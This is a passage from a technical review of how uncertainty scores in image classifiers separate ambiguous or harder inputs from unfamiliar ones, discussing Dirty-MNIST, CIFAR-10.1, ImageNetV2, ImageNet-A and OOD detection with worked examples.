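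The clothing images are harder to defend as ambiguous than the digits. Weiss and colleagues concede that for most pairs of clothing classes, no realistic image could be ambiguous between the two. The generator often just overlays two items, such as a shoe and a bag, and the result is arguably closer to an invalid image than to an ambiguous one.

### Which scores detect ambiguous images

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on ordinary and ambiguous images together, then tested 16 uncertainty scores on four kinds of problem input: ambiguous images, adversarial images (altered slightly to fool a network), corrupted images (for example, blurred), and invalid images (clothing shown to a digit classifier, or digits shown to a clothing classifier). The table gives the AUROC of seven scores for separating each kind from ordinary test images, with the digit classifier first and the clothing classifier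 second.

| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy of 20 networks | 0.97 / 0.89 | not tested | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Mutual information of 20 networks | 0.84 / 0.57 | not tested | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDSA) | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
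| Relative distance to nearest training images (DSA) | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| Density of internal activations (LSA) | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

The scores that did best on ambiguous digits mostly did worse on the other three kinds of input, and vice versa, but there were exceptions. LSA was by far the worst on ambiguous digits and no better than softmax entropy on the other three kinds. Mutual information is meant to exclude ambiguity that the networks have learned about, yet it reached 0.84 on ambiguous digits.

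Corrupted digits keep their correct labels, so they are a covariate shift. The experiment therefore contains all three sets needed to compare difficulty with unfamiliarity. Softmax entropy followed ambiguity (0.97) much more closely than corruption (0.78). Corruption can also make a digit harder to read, so part of the 0.78 may come from difficulty. Weiss and colleagues describe these figures as averages over four network designs, but the figures are identical to those they report for a simple convolutional network alone, so it is unclear how well they represent the other three designs.

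### Entropy and feature density on Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues had already proposed Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which takes two scores from the same network, entropy for ambiguity and feature density for unfamiliarity. To test it, they built Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary MNIST and half generated digits. They generated each image by blending the compressed representations of two digits and decoding the blend, and took labels from the probabilities of existing digit classifiers. They then removed images with high mutual information as junk and selected from the rest to cover a range of entropies.

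The features z of an image are the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer. After training, DDU fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and adds them up:

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the share of training images in class c, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of their features. If q(z) is lower than it is for almost all training images, DDU treats the image as unfamiliar and disregards the prediction. Otherwise, it treats the image as ambiguous if the entropy is high and clear if the entropy is low.

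Suppose each image has two features, and only the first separates 4s from 9s. The 4s are centred at (2, 0) and the 9s at (−2, 0). Both classes are equally common, and each feature has a variance of 1 within each class.

| Image | Features | Entropy (nats) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 | (2, 0) | 0.003 | 0.080 |
| Digit between 4 and 9 | (0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.022 |
| A shoe | (0, 8) | 0.693 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
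| Another shoe | (2, 8) | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Entropy depends only on how the classes compare with each other, so the first shoe has high entropy, like an ambiguous digit, and the second has low entropy, like a clear 4. Density depends on how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and it is very low for both shoes.

On real networks this worked only with a suitable design. The table gives the AUROC between Dirty-MNIST and clothing images.

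| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances, and a ResNet's shortcuts carry differences between inputs forward. Without such measures, a network may give clothing the same features as digits, so density cannot separate the two.

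Mukhoti and colleagues overstate the result when they call the entropy of clothing indistinguishable from that of digits. Half the test digits are ordinary and half are generated, so the AUROC of 0.83 is the average of the AUROCs for the two halves. Neither can exceed 1, so the AUROC between clothing and the generated digits must be at least 0.66. Even against the generated digits, entropy carried some information about unfamiliarity, but far too little to rely on.

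The density score also helped choose which digits to label. Starting from 20 ordinary digits, a network repeatedly picked five more from a pool with 60 generated digits for every ordinary one. When it picked by density, accuracy reached 70% with 240 labelled digits. When it picked by entropy, accuracy peaked at 50%, probably because the network chose ambiguous digits from which it could learn little.

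Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) repeated the Dirty-MNIST experiment in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. In a ResNet-18, density separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.99 both with and without spectral normalisation, so the shortcuts alone seem to have been enough. However, normalisation made entropy worse at separating ordinary from ambiguous digits, lowering the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.84.

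*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST as the main community standard for testing both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian networks. The usual protocol tests whether the aleatoric score separates ordinary digits from ambiguous ones, and whether the epistemic score separates all digits from clothing. Each score can pass its own test while also responding to the property the other is meant to measure. Running each score on the other's test would reveal this, but the study judges their separation by eye from a scatter plot. Mukhoti and colleagues, and Jimenez and Katzfuss, both cite overlapping histograms as evidence that density is unaffected by ambiguity, but histograms can overlap even when density differs moderately between ordinary and ambiguous digits.

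### Training with and without ambiguous digits

All these results come from networks trained on ambiguous digits. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary digits only, and compared the two kinds of network on their own test set. The entropies appear to be in bits, so an even split between two digits would have an entropy of 1.

| | Trained with ambiguous digits | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
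| Average entropy, ambiguous digits | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Average entropy, ordinary digits | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Intended two digits ranked highest | 95% | 32% |

Ambiguous digits raised entropy even in networks that had never trained on any. But those networks usually split their probability between the wrong digits, so their entropy was a poor measure of the ambiguity the generator had created. Their entropy also varied more with the network's design. A DenseNet had an average entropy of 0.96 on ambiguous digits after training with them and only 0.31 without. The radio galaxy networks that trained only on Confident galaxies also trained without ambiguous examples.

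Density probably depends even more on the training data. In the example with 4s and 9s, the digit halfway between the classes has about a quarter of the density of a clear 4. If the centres were at 5 and −5 instead, it would have about 1/130,000 of the density of a clear 4, and DDU might well reject it as unfamiliar. Mukhoti and colleagues criticise DUQ, one of the methods in the skin lesion study, because it makes ambiguous images look far from every class, but fitting a Gaussian to each class can do the same.

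Ambiguous training digits help to prevent this by stretching the Gaussians towards each other. If the variance along the line between those distant centres were 9 instead of 1, the halfway digit would have half the density of a digit at a centre. So the finding that ambiguity does not affect density may hold only for kinds of ambiguity that are common in the training data, as in Dirty-MNIST, where generated digits make up half of the training data.

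### Traces of the generator

A score unaffected by ambiguity would have an AUROC of 0.5 between ordinary and ambiguous digits. LSA had 0.17, so it rated the ambiguous digit as more familiar than the ordinary one in 83% of pairs. Ambiguity is unlikely to make an image look more familiar. A more likely reason is that the networks had trained on thousands of generated digits, which vary less than real handwriting because each autoencoder draws its images from a map with two coordinates. Weiss and colleagues instead take the low values of LSA and the two distance scores as confirmation that these scores detect only out-of-distribution inputs.

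Some test images may have been in the training data. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found overlap between training and test images in both generated sets, and removed 1,392 exact duplicates from 12,000 of Mukhoti and colleagues' generated digits. Such copies would cause any density score to rate ambiguous digits as familiar, so the score would appear less sensitive to ambiguity than it is.

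The generator could also make entropy look better at detecting ambiguity than it is. In Weiss and colleagues' training data, generated digits have split labels and ordinary digits have a single one, so a network could learn to spread its probability whenever an image has the smooth look of a decoder's output. This cannot be the whole explanation, because identifying the right two digits still depends on the image's content, and entropy also rose in networks trained only on ordinary digits. A simple control would be to pass clear digits through the same autoencoders and check that their entropy stays low. Mukhoti and colleagues' set is less exposed to this problem because 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images have an unambiguous label, which Weiss and colleagues consider a flaw.

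### How people read the generated digits

Pavlovic and colleagues also asked people to label some of Mukhoti and colleagues' generated digits and, for comparison, some MNIST digits. For each of the ten classes, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and each image received about six sets of answers. Annotators disagreed about 81% of the generated digits and 40% of the MNIST digits. Both selections included many difficult images by design, so these rates do not describe the full datasets.

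The label people chose most often differed from the generated one for about 33% of the generated digits, compared with 3% for MNIST. The 33% alone does not prove that the generated labels are wrong, because if an image is evenly split between 4 and 9, the majority of a few people will differ from any recorded label about half the time. The test images on which everyone agreed are better evidence, though there were fewer than 100 of them. A LeNet trained on the generated labels matched those labels on 90% of these images but matched people on only 78%, a gap that ambiguity cannot explain.

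The generated labels also carried little information about human doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues correlated a network's confidence late in training with the share of annotators who were unsure about an image. For one of their three designs, the correlation was −0.72 after training on people's labels and −0.10 after training on the generated ones. A network can fit the probabilities in Dirty-MNIST well and still be uncertain about different images than people are.

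Pavlovic and colleagues left Weiss and colleagues' digits out of the labelling because most of them combine half the pixels of one digit with half of another and do not resemble ambiguous handwriting. Real digits can also be hard without being ambiguous. For example, a 5 with a broken stroke or in an unusual style may take some effort to read but have only one correct reading. Neither generated set was designed to include such cases.

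### Density on natural images

On photographs, feature density had a smaller advantage over entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each measure separated those images from photographs of house numbers. Density had an AUROC of 0.979 and entropy 0.944. They note that entropy detects unfamiliar images well when nearly all the familiar ones are clear, as in CIFAR-10. On a difficult set of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, density reached only 0.594 with a ResNet-50, and entropy was near chance at 0.507.

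Some evidence from ImageNet supports using two scores. Hofman, Damke and colleagues compared many methods in *probly* (2026) and found a plain network highly competitive at flagging its own likely errors. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images from unrelated collections. Errors have many causes besides ambiguity, so this is only indirect evidence. Mucsányi and colleagues provided more direct evidence by pairing Mahalanobis distance with the entropy of a plain network. The two scores performed reasonably well at their separate tasks and were not strongly correlated, perhaps because they come from different parts of the network.

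In satellite images, density seems to respond to both ambiguity and unfamiliarity. *Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)* (2025) applied DDU to a network that assesses how natural a landscape is. The images with the highest uncertainty typically showed clouds, little texture, or visually ambiguous terrain such as bare rock and open water. The paper attributes their low density to unfamiliarity, but ambiguity would explain these examples just as well.

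*Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) interprets the same kind of score in the opposite way. It fits a single Gaussian to the features of all its reference images and treats distance from the centre as aleatoric uncertainty, on the grounds that blur, occlusion and noise move features away from those of clean images. Both interpretations can be right about the same photograph. For example, a badly blurred street scene is rare in a collection of sharp ones, and it has also lost detail that further training would not restore.

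## Re-collected and filtered photographs: harder, or from a different distribution?

Photographs carry no traces of a generator, but it is difficult to find harder ones that don't also differ in other ways. Two of the best-known harder sets were not designed to be harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, asked whether years of tuning on the same test images had made the published accuracies on CIFAR-10 too optimistic. They repeated the procedure that had produced CIFAR-10 and tested existing classifiers on the new set, CIFAR-10.1. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet and called the new set ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2.

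### Repeating the original procedure

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. The most common keyword for CIFAR-10's aeroplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set with more airliners would have differed in content. Recht and colleagues therefore took new pictures from Tiny Images with keywords in the same proportions as in CIFAR-10. One researcher picked candidates using the original instructions, and another removed any that seemed unclear. They ran no classifier on the images until the set of about 2,000 was complete, so no network's errors or uncertainty influenced the choice.

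On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. Tuning to the old test images therefore doesn't explain the lower accuracy on the new ones, because later, more heavily tuned networks would then have gained little on the new set. Chance doesn't explain the drop either, because the margin of error on 2,000 images is only one or two points.

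Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model in which the new images are just harder. Each image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new images have a higher mean difficulty and the same variance, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. For the VGG network in the table, it falls by 0.44. Subtracting 0.44 from the other classifiers' values gives the predictions in the last column.

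| Classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | used for the fit |
| An early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.2% |

One number accounts for nearly all the differences between classifiers. But a slight blur on every new image could lower all the accuracies in much the same way, so the good fit does not show that the new images differ from the originals only in difficulty. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration rather than the true explanation.

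### Checks for other differences

Any harder set has a different distribution from its source, so the question is whether the new images differ in anything besides the share of hard ones. Recht and colleagues ran several checks on CIFAR-10.1.

They first looked for test images that nearly duplicate training images. About 800 of the 10,000 old test images do, and most networks classify almost all of these correctly. The new test set has none. Removing the near-duplicates from the old test set lowers the accuracy of a 93%-accurate network only to 92.4%, so this kind of familiarity explains 0.6 points of a drop of about 8.

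If the new images were of an unfamiliar kind, training on some of them should help with the rest. Recht and colleagues added 1,010 new images to the 50,000 original training images, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the remaining 1,011. They did this twice, with different random halves of the new images. Accuracy was 85.06% and 85.36%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images and about 93% on the old test set. With 1,011 test images the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, but not one large enough to close the 8-point gap between the new and old test sets. The check is limited because the new images made up only 2% of the training data, and a network might need more examples than that to learn a new kind of image.

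*CIFAR 10.2*, a dataset by Lu, Nott and colleagues, has enough images for a stronger version of this check. It accompanied the paper *Harder or Different?* (2020), also comes from Tiny Images, and has 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. One could train one network on 10,000 old images and another on the 10,000 new ones, then test both on both test sets. If the new images are only harder, both networks should do worse on the new test set by a similar amount. If they come from a different distribution, each network should do better than the other on the test set that matches its training images.

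Another check is to train a network to tell the old images from the new ones. Recht and colleagues trained such networks on 1,600 images from each set. The best was right on 53.1% of 800 other images, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.6% to 56.6%, so it may have done no better than chance.

This check rules out an obvious difference between the sets, such as a change in colour balance throughout, but not a difference large enough to explain the whole drop in accuracy. A classifier's accuracy on two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the smallest share of labelled images one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. A drop of 8 points therefore requires a distance of only 0.08, at which even the best possible discriminator would be right only (1 + 0.08)/2 = 54% of the time.

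Nine graduate students also labelled the images that most networks got wrong, about 5% of each set. On average, the students were right on 77.2% of the old images and 78.0% of the new ones, so the new images in this group were no harder for people than the old ones. But these images were chosen because most networks got them wrong, so the comparison does not show whether people would find the new set as a whole harder.

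### Matching photographs by selection frequency

Every image in ImageNetV2 has a human measure of difficulty, called its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had done. They then showed annotators grids of 48 images and asked them to click on every image that contained a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who clicked on it. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs, so those images have selection frequencies too.

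They built three test sets from this pool, each with 10,000 images, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. MatchedFrequency has the same distribution of selection frequencies as ImageNet, as far as they could measure. It is the version usually called ImageNetV2. Threshold0.7 contains images that at least 70% of annotators selected, and TopImages has the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

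| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets come from the same pool, and Recht and colleagues removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets. Selection frequency therefore strongly predicts how difficult images are for networks, and it can be measured without running one. But it does not show why an image is hard. Annotators might overlook a small object or not know what a rare breed of dog looks like, and neither makes the image itself ambiguous.

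*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that most of the 11.8-point drop came from bias in how the two sets of photographs were matched on selection frequency. The original ImageNet photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of MatchedFrequency, so the drop had seemed to result from some other difference. But each image's selection frequency was estimated from only about ten annotators, and the noise in such estimates can bias the match between two groups even if it averages out for each image separately.

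As a made-up example, suppose annotators select clear images 90% of the time and unclear ones 50% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's images are clear, because they have already been filtered, but only 30% of the raw Flickr pool is. Now take an image from each that 8 of 10 annotators selected. A clear image gets this result with probability 0.194 and an unclear one with probability 0.044. By Bayes' rule, the ImageNet photograph has a 98% chance of being clear, and the Flickr photograph only 65%. Their expected true selection frequencies are 0.89 and 0.76, although both were measured at 0.80, so matching images on measured frequency makes the new set harder on average.

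Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the true frequencies in the pool follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and those in ImageNet follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. With n annotators per image, the matched set is a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × the pool's distribution

If α and β are both 2, a set matched with ten annotators is 71% the intended set and 29% the unfiltered pool. Forty annotators would raise the intended share to 91%.

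Engstrom and colleagues measured the real bias by showing both sets to 40 new annotators per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the study accepted only annotators with a good record, but the order of the two sets reversed. The bias also appears in the original annotations. Repeating the matching with only five of the ten annotators increased the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

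They then estimated how accurate networks would be on ImageNetV2 if its images were reweighted to match ImageNet's true selection frequencies. Using the 40 annotations directly reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. That estimate is still too high, because 40 annotations are also noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, gave 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

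Networks are less accurate on ImageNetV2, and the correction changes only the explanation. About 8 points of the 11.7-point drop arise because the new photographs are harder for people to recognise as members of their class. By that standard, which is independent of the tested network, ImageNetV2 is mostly a harder in-distribution set. The result does not apply to CIFAR-10.1, whose makers did not match on selection frequency.

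### What else is different about the new photographs

The remaining 3.6 points may include some bias. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some annotators click more readily than others, a difference their model doesn't account for. The ImageNet photographs also passed selection by two groups of annotators, years apart and perhaps with different ideas of a good example, while the new ones passed only the later group's.

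The photographs may also differ in content. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that looks for such differences automatically. One model captions small samples from two sets, and from these captions GPT-4 proposes descriptions that fit one set better than the other. CLIP then scores how well each description separates the full sets.

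The highest-scoring description of how ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet was "photos taken from Instagram". All of ImageNet's images date from before 2012, but some of ImageNetV2's date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million users to 300 million. The system also found that ImageNetV2 has more people posing for a picture in the "dining table" class and more men's gymnastics in the "horizontal bar" class. Some of the gymnasts were competing at the 2012 Olympics, which took place after ImageNet was collected.

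Dunlap and colleagues conjecture that this shift in time may have had a large effect on accuracy, but their own figures suggest a modest one, at least for the presence of people. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of comparable images without, and a ResNet-101 68.8% and 72.3%. Even if the share of images with people were 20 percentage points higher in ImageNetV2, this would lower accuracy by less than one point. Other features of social media photographs, such as filters, could add to that. The system can find a real difference between two sets that is not the reason one of them is harder.

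### Entropy on the re-collected images

Recht and colleagues measured accuracy but not uncertainty. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) measured entropy on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and more labelling errors. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they averaged the probabilities of several ResNets and computed the entropy of the average. They then averaged that entropy over all the epochs. They trained the networks without the usual random changes to the images, so their accuracy is low even on the ordinary test set.

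| Test set | Average entropy (nats) | Accuracy after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

Şimşek and colleagues define difficulty as this entropy, which would be circular here because the question is whether uncertainty follows difficulty. But people chose the images in CIFAR-10.1 without consulting any network, so the higher entropy on those images is a finding rather than a consequence of how they were selected. The averages include the early epochs, when networks are unsure about almost everything, so a finished network would be more confident than they suggest.

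They then asked whether accuracy drops only because the new set has a larger share of high-entropy images. They grouped the old test images by entropy, measured the accuracy in each group, and recalculated the overall accuracy using the new set's proportions. For example, a network might be right on 95% of low-entropy images and 55% of high-entropy ones. If 70% of the old images have low entropy, its accuracy on them is 83%. If only 45% of the new images do, its predicted accuracy is 73%. If its measured accuracy on the new images is 71%, the remaining 2 points of the drop come from new images being harder than old ones with the same entropy.

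Most of the drop did come from high-entropy images, and the predictions were best for CIFAR-10.1. However, the predictions depended on when in training the entropy was measured. Entropies from the first few epochs made the predicted accuracy too low, and entropies from late in training made it too high. The fifth epoch worked best, but choosing it requires comparing the predictions with the true accuracies. The late entropies, which are the relevant ones for someone using a finished network, rose on the new images, but not by enough to account for all the extra errors.

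Some errors had low entropy. The networks agreed in classifying aeroplanes above the sea as ships and dogs with pointed ears as cats. Other low-entropy errors were mislabelled images, such as cars labelled "truck".

### When confidence falls by less than accuracy

Comparing average softmax confidence with accuracy tests whether uncertainty rises enough on harder images. If each confidence were the true probability that the prediction for that image is correct, average confidence would equal accuracy on any set of images, however hard, provided the images were selected by their inputs and not their labels. If a network's accuracy falls from 76% to 64% while its average confidence falls only from 80% to 74%, its uncertainty has risen with difficulty, but only half as much as its error rate.

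A network that is well calibrated on the ordinary test set can still be overconfident on a harder one. Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to two equally common kinds of image, and is right on 90% of one and 70% of the other. It is perfectly calibrated on the two together. On a harder set that contains only the second kind, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is 70%. A shortfall like this means the images are hard in a way the network's confidence does not reflect, but it does not show whether the confidence is a little too high on many images or far too high on a few.

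*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested how well confidence predicts accuracy on a new set without labels. The study used twelve kinds of ImageNet network and six shifted sets, which included ImageNetV2 photographs, video frames, sketches, and renditions such as paintings. Estimates that assumed the same accuracy as on ImageNet were off by an average of 23 points. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points.

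Part of that error was already present on ImageNet, where most networks are somewhat overconfident. Guillory and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy on ImageNet. In the example above, this gives 76 − (80 − 74) = 70%, which is closer to the true 64% than the 74% from confidence alone. The average error of these estimates was 7.2 points. If they were all too high, as the researchers' description of average confidence suggests, confidence fell by roughly 16 points while accuracy fell by 23.

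The best method tested used artificially corrupted images to learn how much accuracy falls for each one-point drop in confidence. It reduced the error to 5.0 points, compared with 7.5 when entropy replaced confidence.

In these networks, average confidence matched accuracy more closely on photographs than on images in a different style. On TopImages, the easiest version of ImageNetV2, it was within 5 points of accuracy. It was furthest off on sketches and renditions. Even the best estimates of accuracy for those two sets were worse than plain average confidence on the photograph-only sets. But accuracy also fell much more on the sketches and renditions, so some of the difference may reflect the size of the shift rather than its type.

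Guillory and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from how differently the network represented the two sets. When they had only corrupted images to learn from, a discriminator's success at telling the sets apart predicted accuracy hardly better than assuming that accuracy would not change. This is another reason not to judge how hard a set is by how easily a network can recognise it as new.

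The newest networks in the comparison are ResNets from about 2020 trained on heavily altered images, so the figures may not hold for current models. Dunlap and colleagues note that CLIP, from 2021, loses less accuracy on ImageNetV2 than a ResNet does, but this does not show that CLIP's confidence falls by the right amount.

### Photographs kept because a network got them wrong

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of real, unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. These images count as hard because a network got them wrong, as with the top tier of skin lesions, which the other networks had all misclassified. Selecting images this way has a predictable effect on confidence.

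Take a perfectly calibrated network and 1,000 images. It has 95% confidence on half of them and 55% on the other half, so it makes 25 errors in the first half and 225 in the second. Now keep only the 250 errors. Accuracy on this set is zero, but average confidence is

(25 × 95% + 225 × 55%) / 250 = 59%

The network is as well calibrated as it was before the filtering. The filter removed every correct prediction, including those that justified the network's confidence, and raised the share of confident errors from 2.5% of the original images to 10% of the filtered ones. Average confidence is still lower than the 75% on all 1,000 images, because a network with useful confidence makes most of its errors when it is unsure. A fall in confidence on such a set therefore shows only that confidence is related to errors, and a large gap between confidence and accuracy does not prove poor calibration.

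Results on ImageNet-A look much like this example. In Guillory and colleagues' comparison, the ResNet-50 had the largest drop in accuracy, 91.8 points, as expected, since the photographs were filtered using that design. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was therefore at most about 8%. The average drop for all the networks was 87 points, so the others mostly failed on the same photographs. Average confidence differed from true accuracy by 47.6 points, compared with 9.2 on the six other sets. Since average accuracy was at most 13%, average confidence must have been between 48% and 61%. Learning from corrupted images reduced this error only to 38.9 points, and learning from the other shifted sets reduced it to 29.3.

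For a network that took no part in the filtering, the distortion depends on how many errors it shares with the ResNet-50. If it shares most of them, the filtering has removed most of its correct predictions too. For a newer model that classifies many of these photographs correctly, the set is closer to an ordinary test on hard images, and a gap between the model's confidence and accuracy would be better evidence of overconfidence. For the older networks, it would be more informative to compare their confidence on ImageNet-A with their confidence on the ordinary ImageNet images they get wrong. In the example, confidence on those ordinary images is 59%, and only higher confidence on ImageNet-A would suggest that its photographs are misleading in a way that the ordinary misclassified images are not.

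## Ambiguous ImageNet photographs compared with photographs of unseen classes

ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A contain only photographs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so neither can be used to test whether a score that is high on hard photographs is just as high on objects the network has no label for. Li and colleagues made this comparison using softmax confidence, entropy and two similar scores.

### Photographs with several valid labels

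A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug. All three are ImageNet classes, but ImageNet records only one label per photograph. Li and colleagues used the ImageNet-ReaL annotations to find photographs with more than one valid label. Hagos and Lundström put these at about 16% of the collection. These photographs come from the same source as the training data, and networks train on many similar ones, so they avoid the main problem with the Uncertain galaxies and indeterminate lesions.

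Ambiguous ImageNet photographs are hard in a slightly different way from a smudged 4, because each object may be clear but it is uncertain which one ImageNet recorded as the label. A network that splits its probability evenly between desk, laptop and mug has an entropy of 1.10 nats, although any of the three answers would be acceptable.

Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet and one much larger network pretrained on images from the internet. Uncertainty was clearly higher on multi-label photographs than on other ImageNet photographs. For unseen classes they used ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that excludes anything overlapping with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The AUROC for separating multi-label photographs from ImageNet-OOD by uncertainty was only about 0.6, so having several valid labels raised uncertainty almost as much as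 having none.

Multi-label photographs alone cannot make detection poor overall. The AUROC for all ImageNet photographs is the average of the AUROCs for single-label and multi-label photographs, weighted by the number of each. If the scores separated every single-label photograph perfectly from ImageNet-OOD, and the AUROC for the 16% with multiple labels were 0.6, the overall AUROC would still be 0.94.

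The larger problem is unseen objects that get low uncertainty. Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted how many out-of-distribution (OOD) images it also accepts. For softmax confidence, the average over 14 networks and three OOD sets was 66.5%, and for the other scores it was over 60%. An uninformative score would accept 95%, so these scores help, but they still accept most unseen objects. All the scores were close to chance on one class of textures, "striped".

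Ambiguous photographs affect this measure more than they affect the AUROC. In 1,000 ordinary photographs, the threshold rejects the 50 most uncertain. If all 50 are among the about 160 photographs with several labels, the other 110 pass. The threshold then rejects a photograph of an unseen object only if the classifier is more uncertain about it than about roughly two-thirds of the multi-label photographs.

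### Which class, or which source

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these scores would solve the problem, because entropy measures uncertainty about which known class to assign, not about where the input came from.

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs is shown their aeroplane. It has learned to respond to two shapes, pointed ears and a long muzzle, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its raw score for "cat" minus its raw score for "dog" is 4 × (ears − muzzle).

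| Photograph | Ears | Muzzle | Probability of "cat" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.165 |
| Pet seen from behind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Aeroplane with a prominent tail fin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.165 |
| Aeroplane with fin and nose visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs responds to an aeroplane's tail fin as it would to a pointed ear. It then gives the aeroplane the same output as a clear cat, so an entropy threshold would accept the aeroplane but flag an ambiguous pet. Wings would distinguish the aeroplane from both animals, but they do not help to tell cats from dogs, so training does not push the network to represent them. Li and colleagues found a real case in a small network trained on cars and trucks. It classified most dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped almost completely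 with its confidence on real trucks.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, put the distinction formally. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

where the two densities describe how often the OOD source and the training source produce x. No labels appear in it. If someone merged "cat" and "dog" into a single class, "pet", the entropy of the pet seen from behind would fall from 0.693 nats to zero, and this ratio would stay the same.

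For some test sets, however, the two tasks are the same. For a harder in-distribution set, the ratio is w(x)/a, as for the Uncertain galaxies, so the best detector is w(x), the chance that x counts as hard. Whether uncertainty is a good OOD score therefore depends on how the OOD set differs from the source. Ambiguity helps little in finding photographs of aeroplanes among those of pets, but it would be ideal for finding a set of badly lit pet photographs.

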